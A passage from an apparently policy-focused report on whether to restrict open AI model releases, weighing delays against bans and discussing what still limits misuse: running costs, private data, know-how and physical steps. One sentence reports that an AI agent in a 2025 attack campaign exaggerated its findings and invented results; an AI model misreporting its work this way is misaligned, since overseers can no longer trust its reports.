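*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes the more general objection that restrictions block good uses along with bad ones and become less practical as the number of developers grows. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* warns that controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy, constant investment and even military confrontation. That control was partly enforceable only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, whereas a model's parameters are a file that people can copy at almost no cost.

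The evidence supports delaying some releases more than it supports a permanent ban. A delay is most useful when a model has a new dangerous ability and defenders are already making repairs, as they were in Project Glasswing. It does little about abilities that people can already get by downloading a model. The two sides of this debate may also be fairly close, since Toner finds that many people who call for nonproliferation would, when pressed, accept holding back open releases by a year or two, which is close to her own view.

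### What slows the spread after reproduction becomes cheap

**Running costs** still limit what people can do with a model they have downloaded. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Storing them at half a byte each takes 1,400 gigabytes of memory, which would require 44 RTX 5090 graphics cards, or about $88,000 at the launch price of $1,999 each. Paying a hosting company is cheaper for occasional use, but the bill grows with the number of tasks. At AISI's prices, spending 100 million tokens on each of 10,000 targets would cost about $12,000 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $460,000 with GLM-5.2. Cost is therefore little obstacle to an attacker who can make do with a cheap model, but one who needs a stronger model has to choose targets more carefully.

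**Private data** doesn't come with a public model. A manufacturer's records of past faults may be the only good data for training a system to predict new ones. Pilz and colleagues note that high-quality data often determines performance in specialised fields, so whoever owns it can stay ahead even after the computing becomes cheap. A lack of data also limits attackers. Woodward and Rogoyski cite NCSC tests from March 2026 in which models did much worse at stages of an attack for which they had little training data, such as working out how a program works without its source code.

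Know-how is a weaker barrier than it was, because skills that are hard to learn can spread quickly once someone builds them into a tool. In the 2025 campaign against thirty organisations, the agent exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so skilled people had to check its work. A year later, the attacker in Argentina could leave most of the planning to free software and an open model.

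Physical steps remain a barrier even after training becomes cheap. Someone with a design for a dangerous virus still needs DNA, laboratory equipment and practice in using them. Pilz and colleagues recommend controls on equipment and DNA orders because these can work even when the knowledge is widely available. Useful discoveries face similar delays. If a model proposes a drug, a chemist still has to make it and doctors have to test it on patients. A cyber attack needs no laboratory, so governments have no comparable physical step at which to stop one.
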